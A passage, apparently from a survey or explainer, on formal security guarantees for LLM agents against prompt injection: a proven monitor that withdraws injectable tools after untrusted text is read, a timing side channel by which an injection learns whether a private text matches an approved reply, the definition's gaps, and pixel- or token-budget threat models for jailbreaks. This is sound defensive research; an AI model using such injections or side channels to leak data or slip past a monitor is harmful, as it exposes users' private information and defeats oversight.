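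Dongol gave a computer-checked proof of a theorem that covers even attacks nobody has tried. The agent is secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and does so as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The theorem allows the model to treat any text as an instruction, but it assumes that each injection can trigger only one tool call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. The attacker sees the content and order of the messages but not their timing.

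Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on whether the attacker can observe timing. Suppose the user must approve the exact wording of each reply, and an injection tries to send a private text before the approved reply. The monitor allows this only if the two texts are identical. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives earlier if the texts match, so an attacker who can time its arrival learns whether they do.

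The definition has large gaps. A monitor that blocks every action satisfies it, so the agent's usefulness needs a separate test. The definition doesn't cover an injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything, although a simple check for forbidden actions would catch it. It also excludes agents that choose every step as they go, because they have no fixed plan from which to build a reference agent.

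### Where norm budgets return

Many language models also accept images, whose pixel values can change by tiny amounts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) notes that this exposes the models to weaknesses already known from computer vision. As with image classifiers, an evaluator can choose a picture and limit each pixel's change to ε.

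For a classifier, the limit on changes to the picture is supposed to keep the right answer the same. A jailbreak doesn't need the limit for this, because a forbidden answer stays forbidden whatever the picture shows, so an attacker who uploads a picture has no reason to keep it close to an original. A limit on visible changes makes more sense for prompt injection, where a third party may put the picture on a page that the user also sees. Even then, the picture only has to avoid looking suspicious, as with the altered advertisements.

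A threat model for text can also set a budget, such as a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker may change. The 2023 paper lists this option but recommends keeping such limits as loose as possible, because a defence built for a narrow threat model is more likely to fail once the limits are relaxed.
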